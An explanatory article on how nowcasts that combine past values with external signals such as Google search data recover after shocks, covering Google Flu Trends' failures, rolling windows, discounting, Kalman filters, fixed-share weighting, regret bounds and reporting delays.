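# How fast a combined forecast recovers from a shock by reweighting past data and external signals

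## Forecasts built from past values and external signals

Official statistics on illness, unemployment and national output appear days or months after the period they describe. Forecasters fill the gap with a nowcast, an estimate of the current value made before the official figure appears. They can use history terms, which are predictors drawn from the series itself, such as last week's value or the value a year ago. They can also use an external signal, a predictor from outside the series that is usually available sooner, such as the volume of web searches on a subject. Many nowcasts use both and give each a weight, which the forecaster estimates from past data and can re-estimate as results come in. When an epidemic or another shock changes the pattern on which those weights are based, the nowcast is wrong until the weights, or the data they apply to, reflect the change.

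Much of the evidence on this delay comes from influenza in the United States. Each week, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects counts of patients with influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as fever with a cough or sore throat, from nearly 3,000 health care providers. The ILI rate is the percentage of outpatient visits that fit this definition. CDC releases the rate on a Friday, six days after the week ends, and revises it for several weeks as late reports arrive, according to Kandula and Shaman (2019), *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. In 2009 the delay was about two weeks, according to Doornik (2010), *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*.

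### The two-input forecast

The simplest nowcast that uses both kinds of evidence is a sum of two terms:

ILI forecast for week *t* = *a* × (ILI rate in week *t* − 1) + *b* × (search signal in week *t*)

The weights *a* and *b* are regression coefficients here. Versions used in practice add a constant, further lags and calendar effects, but two terms are enough to show the difficulty. The history term is always late. If flu doubles this week, last week's rate does not reflect it. The signal is up to date, but it measures what people type into a search engine, and the relation between searches and doctor visits can change within days.

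Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 gives the persistence forecast, which sets the next value equal to the last one observed. It works well when values are steady but poorly when they are rising. In CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season*, the unweighted rate stayed at 1.6% from week 40 to week 42 of 2025. It later rose from 2.5% in week 47 to 3.1% in week 48, so a persistence forecast for week 48 would have been 0.6 percentage points too low.

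Persistence is a crude method but a demanding benchmark. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared it with Google Flu Trends, a nowcast that used only searches, over every week from March 2007 to August 2015. The mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, ignoring its sign) was 0.20 percentage points for persistence and 0.38 for Google's model. With the figures CDC first released in place of the later, revised ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A search signal is therefore worth using only if it adds something to last week's rate.

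### Google Flu Trends and two kinds of shock

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. In terms of the formula above, it set *a* to zero. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tested 50 million common search queries one at a time against CDC's figures for nine regions. They kept the 45 that jointly gave the best fit to data held out from the fitting, and added them into a single share of all searches, *Q*. The model was

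logit(*I*) = α × logit(*Q*) + error

where *I* is the ILI rate as a proportion and logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a transformation that stretches proportions onto an unbounded scale. One coefficient α, which they estimated on data from 2003 to 2007, served all nine regions. On 42 later weeks the estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures. After launch the coefficient stayed as it was until Google issued a new version, and last week's ILI rate played no part in the weekly estimate.

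Google Flu Trends first failed within months, when a new H1N1 influenza virus spread across the country in late April 2009, well outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) put the spring peak of the national rate of influenza-like illness at 2.7%, against 1.5% in Google's estimates. In New York City, where the outbreak was severe, emergency departments recorded a peak of 14.3%, while Google's model showed 1.4%. This is a target surge, a shock in which the forecast quantity itself jumps.

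A surge in the target does little harm if the signal rises with it, but in 2009 the signal stayed low. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, traced part of the shortfall to searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These terms made up 42% of the search volume in the model, and people searched for them less than the number of doctor visits would have implied. The season may also have mattered, since people with flu may search with different words in May than in January. On 24 September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, which its engineers had trained on the first months of the pandemic as well as on earlier winters. The new weights arrived about five months after the shock. The new version followed the autumn wave fairly well, peaking at 7.1%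 against an actual 7.7%.

In the winter of 2012–13, the error was in the opposite direction. The ILI rate peaked at 6.1%, while Google's estimate reached 10.6% three weeks later. Olson and colleagues calculated that the model overstated the season's excess illness by a factor of 2.7. A signal surge is a shock in which the external signal jumps far more than the quantity it is meant to track. Ginsberg and colleagues had foreseen that worry among healthy people, or a recall of a popular cold remedy, could increase searches without a matching rise in illness. News coverage is a plausible cause of the 2012–13 surge, but it cannot be the only one, because Google's estimates were already too high the winter before. They exceeded CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, so a slow drift in the signal preceded the surge and added to it. Google revised the model in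 2013 and again in 2014, and closed the service in 2015.

### Level correction and reweighting

Suppose the ILI rate has been steady at 2%, the search signal, on the same scale, is also 2, and the two weights are 0.5 each. The table shows the forecast during a hypothetical surge of each kind. In both cases the weights stay fixed for two weeks, and in the third week the forecaster shifts them to 0.9 on last week's rate and 0.1 on the signal.

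| Shock | Week | Last week's rate | Current signal | Weights | Forecast | Actual rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target surge | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Target surge | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Target surge | 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Signal surge | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Signal surge | 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
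| Signal surge | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

In the target surge, the error halves in week 2 because CDC has published the first high figure and the history term carries it into the forecast. This is level correction, a fall in error that comes from new observations while the weights stay the same. The drop from 1.0 to 0.2 in week 3 comes from reweighting, a change in the weights in response to recent errors. Both effects depend on the same CDC figure, since a forecaster cannot react to an error before the official figure is published. If a forecast refits its weights every week, a chart of its error will show the two effects combined in one falling curve.

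After a signal surge, last week's rate is still correct, so new observations of it don't reduce the error, which stays at 2 points until the weights change or the searches subside. Reweighting can therefore help this simple forecast much more after a signal surge than after a target surge. But the new weights make the forecast less accurate if flu later rises and the signal registers the rise on time. If flu rises to 4%, for example, the first week's forecast is 3.0% with the old weights and 2.2% with the new ones.

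Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, sets out the theory behind level correction. If the mean of a series jumps without warning from μ to μ*, a model with the old mean built in misses by about μ* − μ in every period until someone updates it. The persistence forecast makes that error only once, because its next forecast starts from an observation that already reflects μ*. In calm periods, however, persistence is less accurate. If each observation is the mean plus independent noise of variance σ², the persistence error is this week's noise minus last week's. Its variance is 2σ², twice that of a forecaster who knew the mean. Castle also warns that persistence cannot cope with exponential growth. When a rate doubles every week from 1%, persistence misses by 1 point, then 2, then 4.

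Doornik built a regression of the ILI rate on its own recent values and on calendar effects such as school holidays, without search data, and re-estimated it only once a year. After the ILI rate jumped at the end of April 2009, this model took one week to correct its one-week-ahead forecasts and two weeks to correct its two-week-ahead forecasts. Its coefficients did not change during those weeks, so reweighting played no part in the correction. Google Flu Trends, in Doornik's words, "never recovers", because it did not use past outcomes.

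### What counts as recovery

Recovery time is the number of periods after a shock until forecast error returns to a stated level, such as its average before the shock. It therefore depends on the level chosen. With the weights fixed at 0.5, the forecast in the table recovers from the target surge in week 2 if the level is an error of 1 point, but never recovers if the level is half a point.

Whether Doornik's regression recovered quickly depends on the definition of recovery. It caught up with the jump in one week. But its root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.55 points in one-week-ahead forecasts over nine weeks from early July 2009, compared with 0.22 in the 2007–08 season. Under the stricter definition, which requires error to return to its earlier average, the model had not recovered by the end of the summer. However, the autumn wave began to build during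 those nine weeks, and an analyst could fairly count it as a second shock and time the recovery from it separately.

A claim that a forecast recovered within some number of weeks means little without its threshold and error measure, and the choice of measure can matter even more than the threshold. Correlation measures whether two series move together, not how far apart they are. For the spring wave of 2009, which Google's model missed, Olson and colleagues still found an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.91 between its national estimates and the ILI rate. Cook and colleagues examined almost the same months, but started about four weeks earlier, left out two weeks of exceptional media attention, and found a correlation of only 0.29. They calculated a root mean squared error of 0.8 points for the wave, up modestly from 0.6 before the pandemic, because flu rates are low in summer and even a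 bad miss is small in absolute terms. The error looks far worse as a percentage of the actual rate. By Doornik's figures, the model's average error rose from 18% in 2007–08 to roughly two-thirds in the nine weeks from July 2009.

### Weights in a regression and weights on finished forecasts

So far the weights have been coefficients on predictors inside one model. A forecaster can also take several finished forecasts, each with its own method, and average them:

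combined forecast = *w*₁ × forecast 1 + *w*₂ × forecast 2 + …

The weights in a combined forecast usually add up to one. Setting them by past performance goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers using weights derived from each set's past errors. The combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original.

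One way to combine forecasts is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors, each weight is inversely proportional to that forecast's error variance, so variances of 1 and 4 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of such methods, that the derivation assumes unbiased forecasts and stable error variances. A shock can break both assumptions at once. Some forecasters weight every forecast equally instead of estimating weights.

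The invented example can be treated as a regression or as a combination of forecasts, because a search signal on the ILI scale is itself a finished forecast and last week's rate is the persistence forecast. The two methods differ when a signal is informative but wrongly scaled. In 2012–13 Google's national estimates had an R² of 0.90 with the ILI rate, but the regression line between the two had a slope of 1.91, so the signal tracked the epidemic at nearly double its size. A regression can roughly halve the signal's coefficient and keep its information, whereas shares that must add up to one can only move weight away from the inflated forecast, which loses that information. However, a combination doesn't require access to how its members work, and a member that corrects its own inflated level lowers the average even if the shares never change. Where the underlying models are known, simulations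 in *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* favoured building one composite model over combining the separate forecasts.

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, applied the regression version to US data from January 2010 to September 2013. Each week they re-estimated two models on a rolling window containing a fixed number of the most recent observations. One model used only past ILI rates, and the other added the current Google Flu Trends figure. Adding the search data cut the mean absolute error by 16.0% with a 32-week window, 21.3% with 16 weeks and 52.7% with 4 weeks. The reduction was largest at 4 weeks because the model without searches became much worse with so few observations, its median error rising from 0.095 points at 32 weeks to 0.137 at 4. The median error of the model with searches also rose, from 0.067 to 0.082,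 so faster reweighting increased the apparent value of the search data without improving the forecast overall.

Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, an average of many decision trees, using recent ILI rates and current and recent search estimates as inputs. The correction reduced mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, the season when the search signal surged. Because they refitted the model every week with the latest ILI rates, the 80% reduction combines the benefit of including past ILI rates with the benefit of reweighting the inputs.

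## How the updating rule sets the speed of reweighting

How quickly a model's weights change depends on the updating rule, which sets how much recent weeks count relative to older ones. A forecaster who refits every Friday on ten years of data still gets nearly the same weights each time, because one new week is a tiny part of the data. Rolling windows, exponential discounting and the Kalman filter update regression coefficients, while exponential weighting updates the share each finished forecast gets in the combination.

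The regression rules are easiest to compare with a single predictor:

*y* = *b* × *x* + noise

Here *y* is the ILI rate and *x* is the search signal, each measured from its own mean, with *x* in standard deviations. A shock changes *b* abruptly, and recovery time is the number of weeks until the estimate of *b* has moved half, or 90%, of the way to the new value. In an ordinary week the signal is one standard deviation from its mean. The recovery times below are illustrative calculations. They ignore noise at first and count only weeks whose official figure is out, so any publication delay adds to them.

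### Rolling windows and leverage

Least squares on a rolling window picks the coefficient with the smallest sum of squared errors over the last *w* weeks. With one predictor the solution is

estimate of *b* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

where both sums run over the window. If the window straddles a shock, the estimate is on average a mixture of the old and new coefficients:

expected estimate = θ × *b*(old) + (1 − θ) × *b*(new)

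*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) gives the old regime's share, θ, as the sum of *x*² over the weeks before the break divided by the sum of *x*² over the whole window. Each week is therefore weighted by the square of its predictor value, *x*.

With a 104-week window, ten ordinary weeks after the shock supply 10 of the 104 units of evidence, so the coefficient has moved about 10% of the way to its value under the new regime. It gets halfway after 52 weeks and 90% of the way after 94.

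The picture changes if the signal is far from its mean. A week in which it lies five standard deviations out counts as 25 ordinary weeks. With 103 ordinary weeks beside it, its share of the evidence is 25/128, so the coefficient moves about 20% of the way at once. If the signal stays that high, the coefficient has moved 33% after two weeks and 50% after four. Statisticians call this pull leverage, and it is how a two-year window can react within a month. (A penalty on large coefficients, which many practical models include, usually makes the move smaller.)

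Leverage depends on the type of shock. In a signal surge, the signal is far from its mean, so each new week provides a lot of evidence about the signal's coefficient. In a target surge with a flat signal, *x* is near zero, so even large misses provide almost no evidence about that coefficient. The history term gains leverage one observation later, when the first high ILI rate becomes last week's value.

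The same arithmetic makes a single bad data point harmful. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.50 and a software fault puts the signal five standard deviations above its mean in a week when illness is at its mean. The estimate drops to 0.40, stays near there for the two years that the faulty week remains in the window, and then jumps back. A genuine surge in the signal produces the same numbers in its first week, so least squares cannot react quickly to a surge without also reacting to a fault.

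A shorter window speeds up recovery, but it isn't always better, even just after a break. For independent, normally distributed data with a zero-mean predictor, Pesaran and Timmermann derived the expected squared forecast error:

σ² + ω²(*b*(old) − *b*(new))² × *v*₁(*v*₁ + 2) / [*v*(*v* + 2)] + σ²/(*v* − 2)

The window holds *v* weeks, *v*₁ of them from before the break. The noise has variance σ² and the predictor has variance ω². The middle term is the error from using data from before the break, and the last term is the error from estimating a coefficient from few observations.

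If both variances are 1 and the break happened ten weeks ago, a forecaster who uses only those ten weeks has an expected squared error 12.5% above the unavoidable noise. With the full 104 weeks, the excess is 83% if the coefficient changed by 1.0, but only 4% if it changed by 0.2. The two windows do equally well when the change is about 0.38. If the change is smaller, discarding the old data at this stage makes the forecast worse.

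Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that old data are most worth keeping when the break is small or recent, or when the noise increased at the break. They also recommend at least two or three observations per coefficient. Their derivation assumes that the predictors are independent of the noise at every date. Search volume may roughly satisfy this, but last week's ILI rate cannot, because it contains last week's noise. For models with history terms, the formula is therefore useful for understanding the trade-off but cannot be relied on to give the best window.

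### Exponential discounting

In a rolling window, a week counts fully until the day it drops out. Exponential discounting reduces its influence gradually. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ λ^(*t* − *i*) × (error in week *i*)²

where λ, the forgetting factor, lies between 0 and 1. A week-old error counts λ times as much as the newest one, a two-week-old error λ² times as much, and so on. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook on self-adjusting control systems, gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values and recommends a constant factor for relations that change slowly.

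After *k* ordinary weeks in a new regime, the old regime's share of the evidence is λ^*k*. The half-life of old evidence is therefore ln 0.5 / ln λ, which is 6.6 weeks when λ is 0.9 and 34 weeks when λ is 0.98. The old regime's share falls to 10% after 22 weeks and 114 weeks respectively.

Without forgetting, recovery is slower and follows a different curve. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) proves that, when there is no noise and the predictors keep varying, the coefficient error shrinks geometrically, as λ^*k*, for any λ below 1. At λ = 1 it shrinks only as 1/*k*. If a forecaster has 104 weeks of old data and never discards any, the coefficient needs another 104 ordinary weeks to get halfway to its new value and 936 weeks, or 18 years, to get 90% of the way.

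Forecasters usually compute the discounted fit recursively, by adding to the old coefficient a multiple of the latest error. With one predictor, one new week removes this fraction of the coefficient's distance from its new value:

*x*² / (λ*S* + *x*²)

*S* is the discounted sum of past *x*², which settles at 1/(1 − λ) if every week is ordinary. With λ = 0.98, an ordinary week then removes 1 − λ, or 2%, of the distance, while a week at five standard deviations removes 25/74, or 34%. A high-leverage week therefore speeds up reweighting under discounting too, and its effect is larger than in the 104-week window.

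A hazard specific to discounting arises when the predictor stops varying. Old evidence fades and nothing replaces it, so *S* shrinks towards zero and the next observation has an outsized effect on the coefficient. *Adaptive Control* warns that the gain then grows without limit. If the search signal stays at its mean for 20 summer weeks and λ is 0.95, the first ordinary week of autumn moves the coefficient 13% of the way to the value that week alone would imply, instead of the usual 5%.

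A forecaster can also let λ respond to errors. Cai and de Lamare (2013), in *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection*, designed such a rule for mobile receivers, where other users come and go unpredictably. They set λ to 1/(1 + γ), within fixed limits, where γ grows with a running average of the product of consecutive absolute errors. Large errors lower λ, which speeds up tracking, and small errors raise it, which steadies the estimate. Because the rule multiplies consecutive errors, a run of misses should lower λ more than an isolated miss of the same size. This protects against bad data but slows the response, since errors must persist before λ falls.

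In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) kept the factor constant. They chose the value with the lowest error on a validation year that ended in August 2019, and noted that earlier attempts to estimate it continuously had faced computational problems and potential instability. A factor chosen this way suits the amount of change in a normal year, so the forecast may adapt much too slowly in a lockdown.

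### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter replaces the forgetting factor with an explicit assumption about how coefficients move:

*y*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) × *x*(*t*) + noise, with variance σ²

*b*(*t* + 1) = *b*(*t*) + drift, with variance *q*σ²

The ratio *q* compares the week-to-week drift in the coefficient with the noise in the observations. The filter keeps an estimate of *b* along with a variance *P*σ² that measures its uncertainty. When *x* equals 1, each week takes three steps:

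1. Compute the gain, *k* = *P*/(*P* + 1).
2. Add *k* times the forecast error to the estimate of *b*.
3. Set the new *P* to *k* + *q*. The observation has reduced the uncertainty to *k*, and the possibility of drift adds *q*.

Over time the gain settles down. If *P* no longer changes, then *P* = *P*/(*P* + 1) + *q*, which rearranges to *P*² − *qP* − *q* = 0. Taking the positive root and subtracting *q* gives the steady gain:

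*k* = [√(*q*² + 4*q*) − *q*] / 2

*Local Level Model* (Koopman, 2016) gives an equivalent formula for a series whose level drifts, which is the special case where the predictor always equals 1. The algebra is the same for a coefficient if every week is ordinary.

In the steady state, each ordinary week removes a fraction *k* of the coefficient's error, exactly as discounting with λ = 1 − *k* does. Solving for *q* gives *q* = *k*²/(1 − *k*). A gain of 0.02 corresponds to *q* = 0.0004 and a gain of 0.1 to *q* = 0.011, so a forecaster must assume about 27 times as much drift variance to learn five times as fast. With no drift, the gain keeps falling towards zero. *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* (Sabatini, 2026) shows that the filter for a constant quantity then reduces to the ordinary sample mean, in which each new observation gets less weight when it arrives than the one before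 it did.

The filter is more flexible than a single forgetting factor in two ways. First, each coefficient can have its own drift. Obst and colleagues searched over ten separate drift variances, each either zero or a power of two between 2⁻³⁰ and 1, making one change at a time to raise the likelihood of the historical data. A forecaster could likewise let the weight on searches change quickly while keeping the weight on last week's rate nearly fixed.

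The forecaster can also raise the drift for a single period. For the start of the French lockdown, Obst and colleagues set the drift variance to the value they had used for the coefficients' uncertainty before processing any data. They kept it at its normal value on every other day. The filter still started from the old coefficients but treated them as highly uncertain.

Raising *q* for a single week greatly speeds up the adjustment. Suppose the steady gain is 0.02 and the forecaster sets *q* to 1 for the week of the break. *P* rises from 0.02 to 1.02, and the gain on the next observation is 1.02/2.02, or about one half. The following gains are roughly a third, a quarter and a fifth. The coefficient gets halfway to its new value after about one week and 90% of the way after nine weeks, compared with 34 and 114 weeks at the steady gain. The gain then falls back towards 0.02 on its own.

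The reset works only if someone knows the date of the break. A government announces a lockdown, but there is no announcement when worried healthy people start searching for flu symptoms. If the reset is a false alarm, the first observation after it moves the coefficient by half of that week's noise, and the variance of the estimate rises about 25-fold.

### Exponential weights on finished forecasts

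When the weights are shares of finished forecasts, a common rule multiplies each share by a penalty for the latest loss and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one:

new share of forecast *i* ∝ old share of forecast *i* × exp(−η × loss of forecast *i*)

The learning rate η sets the strength of the penalty, and the loss can be a squared error. The rule multiplies penalties round after round, so if two forecasts start out equal, their shares depend only on cumulative losses:

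share of A / share of B = exp[η × (total loss of B − total loss of A)]

B must therefore make up the whole lead that A built before the shock. If A's loss was lower by 1 in each of 50 rounds and B's is lower by 1 in each round afterwards, their total losses are equal again after 50 more rounds. The learning rate multiplies the whole difference between the totals, so it does not change when that difference reaches zero. Only a larger loss gap after the shock shortens the wait. With a gap of 2, B catches up in 25 rounds.

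*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this "slow switch phenomenon" with the same 50-and-50 pattern. At η = 0.01 the weights barely react to either regime. At η = 1 A's share approaches 100% within the first few rounds, but takes many rounds to fall after the switch. By the formula above, A's share at round 50 is 62% at η = 0.01 and indistinguishable from 100% at η = 1, and in both cases it returns to 50% at round 100. The learning rate therefore doesn't affect when the shares become equal, but it does affect how quickly B gains share afterwards. B needs about two more rounds to reach 90% at η = 1, and about 220 at η = 0.01.

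One remedy is to reset all weights to equal values every *K* rounds. Zhang and colleagues proved that this gives a tighter error bound on short intervals, but the forecaster has to choose *K*, and each reset discards the information from earlier rounds. Their own system, OneNet, keeps the slow exponential weights and adds a second set, which a small neural network computes from the latest round. OneNet beat earlier methods on streaming benchmarks.

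### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a simpler remedy, now called fixed share. After each exponential update, every forecast gives up a fraction α of its share to a common pool, and the pool is divided equally among all *d* forecasts:

new share = α/*d* + (1 − α) × share after the exponential update

No forecast's share can fall below α/*d*, which limits how far one forecast can lead another. When a neglected forecast becomes the best one, its share rises from at least α/*d* rather than from near zero.

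Suppose there are two forecasts, A and B, with a share α of 0.02, a learning rate of 1 and a loss gap of 1. During a long period in which A is better, B's weight settles at 1.6%. Once B becomes the better forecast, its weight rises to 5%, 13%, 30% and 54% in successive rounds, so it catches up with A in about four rounds instead of 50. It passes 90% in the seventh round. A loss gap of 1 is large, though. If the loss is the squared error of an ILI forecast in percentage points, a gap of 1 arises, for example, when one forecast misses by a full point and the other is exactly right.

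Under fixed share, the learning rate does affect how long the new leader's weight takes to match the old leader's. With η = 0.1 and everything else the same, it takes 18 rounds. More competitors slow the switch only a little, because the new leader's weight grows exponentially. With 20 forecasts, the minimum weight is 0.1%, and at the original learning rate the two weights match after about seven rounds.

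The best value of α depends on how often the best forecast changes. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) sets α to the expected number of switches divided by one less than the number of rounds. In weekly data, an α of 0.02 suits about one switch a year. For quarterly US output growth from 1948 to 2010, the paper allows 15 switches in 252 quarters, which gives an α of 0.06.

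Shalizi and colleagues also point out that if a shock makes every model in the pool wrong, any rule that only weights their forecasts will shift weight to the least bad model and stay wrong. To address this, they added a new model at regular intervals, fitted at first only to the most recent data, so that the pool always contained models fitted to both long and short histories. In the output example, a new model entered every four years, so the pool could wait up to four years after a sudden break for the next one.

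### Regret bounds and single shocks

The theory behind these rules is based on regret, the forecaster's cumulative loss minus that of a comparator chosen in hindsight. The comparator is usually the best single forecast, so regret can be small even when the weights switch slowly. In the 50-and-50 example, each forecast loses 50 points in total. The combination loses 50.5 under exponential weights with η = 1, if its loss in each round is the weighted average of its members' losses. Its regret is half a point, even though nearly all the weight was on the wrong forecast for most of 50 rounds.

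Tracking regret uses a harder comparator, a sequence that may switch between forecasts. Herbster and Warmuth showed that, with *n* forecasts, *k* switches and ℓ rounds, the excess loss of fixed share grows in proportion to *k* log *n* + *k* log(ℓ/*k*). For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, proved a bound with explicit constants. For *m* switches in *T* rounds it is

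(ln *d*)/η + (*m*/η) ln(*d*/α) + [(*T* − 1 − *m*)/η] ln[1/(1 − α)] + η*T*/8

The first term is the loss from finding the best forecast at the start, the second is the loss from each switch, and the third is the loss from sharing weight when nothing changes. In the 50-and-50 example with α = 0.02 and η = 1, the comparator that switches at the right moment loses nothing, so the bound limits fixed share's loss to 19.8 points. A direct calculation gives a loss of 6.8 points, of which about 4.4 fall in the first ten rounds after the switch.

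The bound limits the total but not its timing. A forecaster could be completely wrong for 19 rounds after a shock, nearly perfect in all others, and still be within it. For recovery time, regret over an interval is more informative, because it compares the forecaster with the best single forecast in every stretch of consecutive rounds. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, calculated the exact worst case of fixed share for an interval that starts in round *t*₁ (after the first round) and ends in round *t*₂:

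ln(*N* − 1) − ln α − (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ln(1 − α)

*N* is the number of forecasts, and α is now the probability of switching to a different forecast. With two forecasts, α = 0.01 here is equivalent to the 0.02 above. The formula uses a logarithmic measure of loss. Under this measure, if the member forecasts have losses of 0 and 1, the combination's loss can exceed the better forecast's by at most 1 per round.

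The excess is then at most 4.6 over a single round, 4.7 over ten rounds and 5.1 over fifty. Over fifty rounds that averages about 0.1 per round, which is a strong guarantee. Over the first four rounds after a shock, the limit is higher than the largest excess that can occur, so it guarantees nothing. A better algorithm would not remove this gap, because Adamskiy and colleagues proved that any algorithm's worst-case interval regret is at least as high as that of some version of fixed share.

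Bounds tuned to long records are even weaker over short stretches. *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019) gives the interval regret of fixed share as of order √(*T* log *NT*) for *N* forecasts and a whole record of length *T*. Ignoring constants, that is about 60 for two forecasts and ten years of weekly data, but if weekly losses lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 60 in fewer than 60 weeks anyway. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes newer algorithms that run separate learners on intervals of many lengths, so that the bound shrinks with the interval. The bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues for intervals of at most τ rounds, √[(τ/2) ln(*e**d*τ)], also shrinks, but only if the forecaster tunes α and η to that length. For two forecasts (*d* = 2) and ten rounds, it is 4.5, an average of almost half the maximum loss per round.

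*Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) shows that squared error allows regret bounds that grow only with the logarithm of time, for a version of fixed share whose α declines. When forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the bound for an interval that ends near round 100 is still about 18, so a forecaster would need at least 36 rounds of maximum loss to exceed it. All these results also compare the forecaster with the available forecasts, not with the truth, so a forecaster can have low regret after a shock and still make large errors.

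### The cost of speed in calm periods

Fast rules are noisy because they average over fewer observations. Exponential discounting gives a week that is *k* weeks old a weight of (1 − λ)λ^*k*. If every week is ordinary, the variance of the estimated coefficient is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The squared forecast error in an ordinary week increases by the same fraction. For a rolling window of *w* weeks, the fraction is 1/*w*.

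| Rule | Weeks to halfway | Weeks to 90% | Extra squared error in calm periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window, 104 weeks | 52 | 94 | 1.0% |
| Discounting, λ = 0.98 | 35 | 114 | 1.0% |
| Rolling window, 20 weeks | 10 | 18 | 5.0% |
| Discounting, λ = 0.9 | 7 | 22 | 5.3% |
| Kalman filter, gain 0.02, drift raised at the break | 1 | 9 | 1.0% |

These illustrative figures are for one predictor in ordinary weeks, rounded up to whole weeks. At equal noise, the forecast recovers faster at first with discounting but finishes recovering sooner with a rolling window. The Kalman filter combines low noise with fast recovery only because the forecaster has supplied the date of the break.

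An extra error of 5% grows roughly in proportion to the number of predictors, and the coefficients become hard to interpret. If noise and signal have the same variance and the true coefficient is 0.50, the estimate stays between about 0.30 and 0.70 in 95% of weeks at a factor of 0.98. At a factor of 0.9, the range widens to about 0.05 to 0.95, so the search signal would appear to swing between nearly useless and nearly decisive even though nothing in the world had changed. Preis and Moat ran into the same problem in real flu data when they shortened their window to four weeks.

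Shares of finished forecasts become noisy in a similar way. Suppose two forecasts are equally good, their errors are independent, and the weekly difference in their losses has a standard deviation of 1. After 50 weeks, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares has a standard deviation of 50^½ × η. With η = 0.01, the shares stay close to 50:50. With η = 1, the luckier forecast typically ends up with a 99.9% share, which doubles the error variance compared with an equal split. Wang and colleagues note that uncertainty in estimated weights is one argument for simple averages.

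Faster reweighting reduces total error only if shocks are large or frequent enough. With noise and signal variances of 1, a coefficient change of size δ adds a total of δ²/(1 − λ²) to the squared errors that follow it. This total is 25.3δ² when λ is 0.98 and 5.3δ² when λ is 0.9, so the faster rule reduces the error by 20δ² per shock. But it also adds 0.043 to the squared error every week, whether or not there is a shock. The faster rule therefore has the lower total error if shocks arrive more often than once every 470δ² weeks. That threshold is 470 weeks (nine years) for a change of 1.0, 118 weeks for a change of 0.5, and 19 weeks for a change of 0.2.

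## Late data, long horizons and weak evidence as limits on speed

A forecaster can reweight only in response to known errors. After a shock, those errors may arrive late, rest on figures that the statistical agency later revises, or be too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. Even when an error is large, the forecaster may not be able to tell which predictor has the wrong weight. Shortening the window or raising the learning rate does not remove these limits.

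### The wait for the first error

If a forecaster predicts *h* weeks ahead and the official data come out *d* weeks late, the error becomes known *h* + *d* weeks after the forecast. For example, with a four-week horizon and a two-week delay, a forecast made in week 0 covers week 4, and the figure for week 4 comes out in week 6.

Suppose a shock in week 0 changes how the predictors relate to the outcome. The forecaster makes six forecasts, in weeks 0 to 5, before learning the error of any forecast made since the shock. The first such error arrives in week 6 and can change the weights in that week's forecast, which covers week 10. Level correction starts earlier, because the official figure for week 0 appears in week 2 and enters that week's forecast, for week 6, as a history term. Forecasts for weeks 6 to 9 can therefore benefit from level correction but not from weights learned under the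 new conditions.

Errors that arrive during weeks 2 to 5 come from forecasts made before the shock. They can show that something has changed, but not how the predictors' new values relate to outcomes four weeks later. A regression refitted on these cases would match predictor values from before the shock with outcomes from after it.

The wait matters most for the fastest rules. If the forecaster raises a Kalman filter's drift at the break, the filter needs only one observation to get halfway to the new coefficient, but here that observation takes six weeks to arrive. A 104-week rolling window needs 52 observations to get that far, so the same wait lengthens its recovery by only about a tenth.

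Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much such a wait increased forecast error for three neural forecasting models on five datasets, at horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps. They updated each model either with the latest complete outcome, which was a full horizon old, or with an outcome only one step old, which no forecaster could have had. Mean squared error was on average 107% higher with the delayed outcomes.

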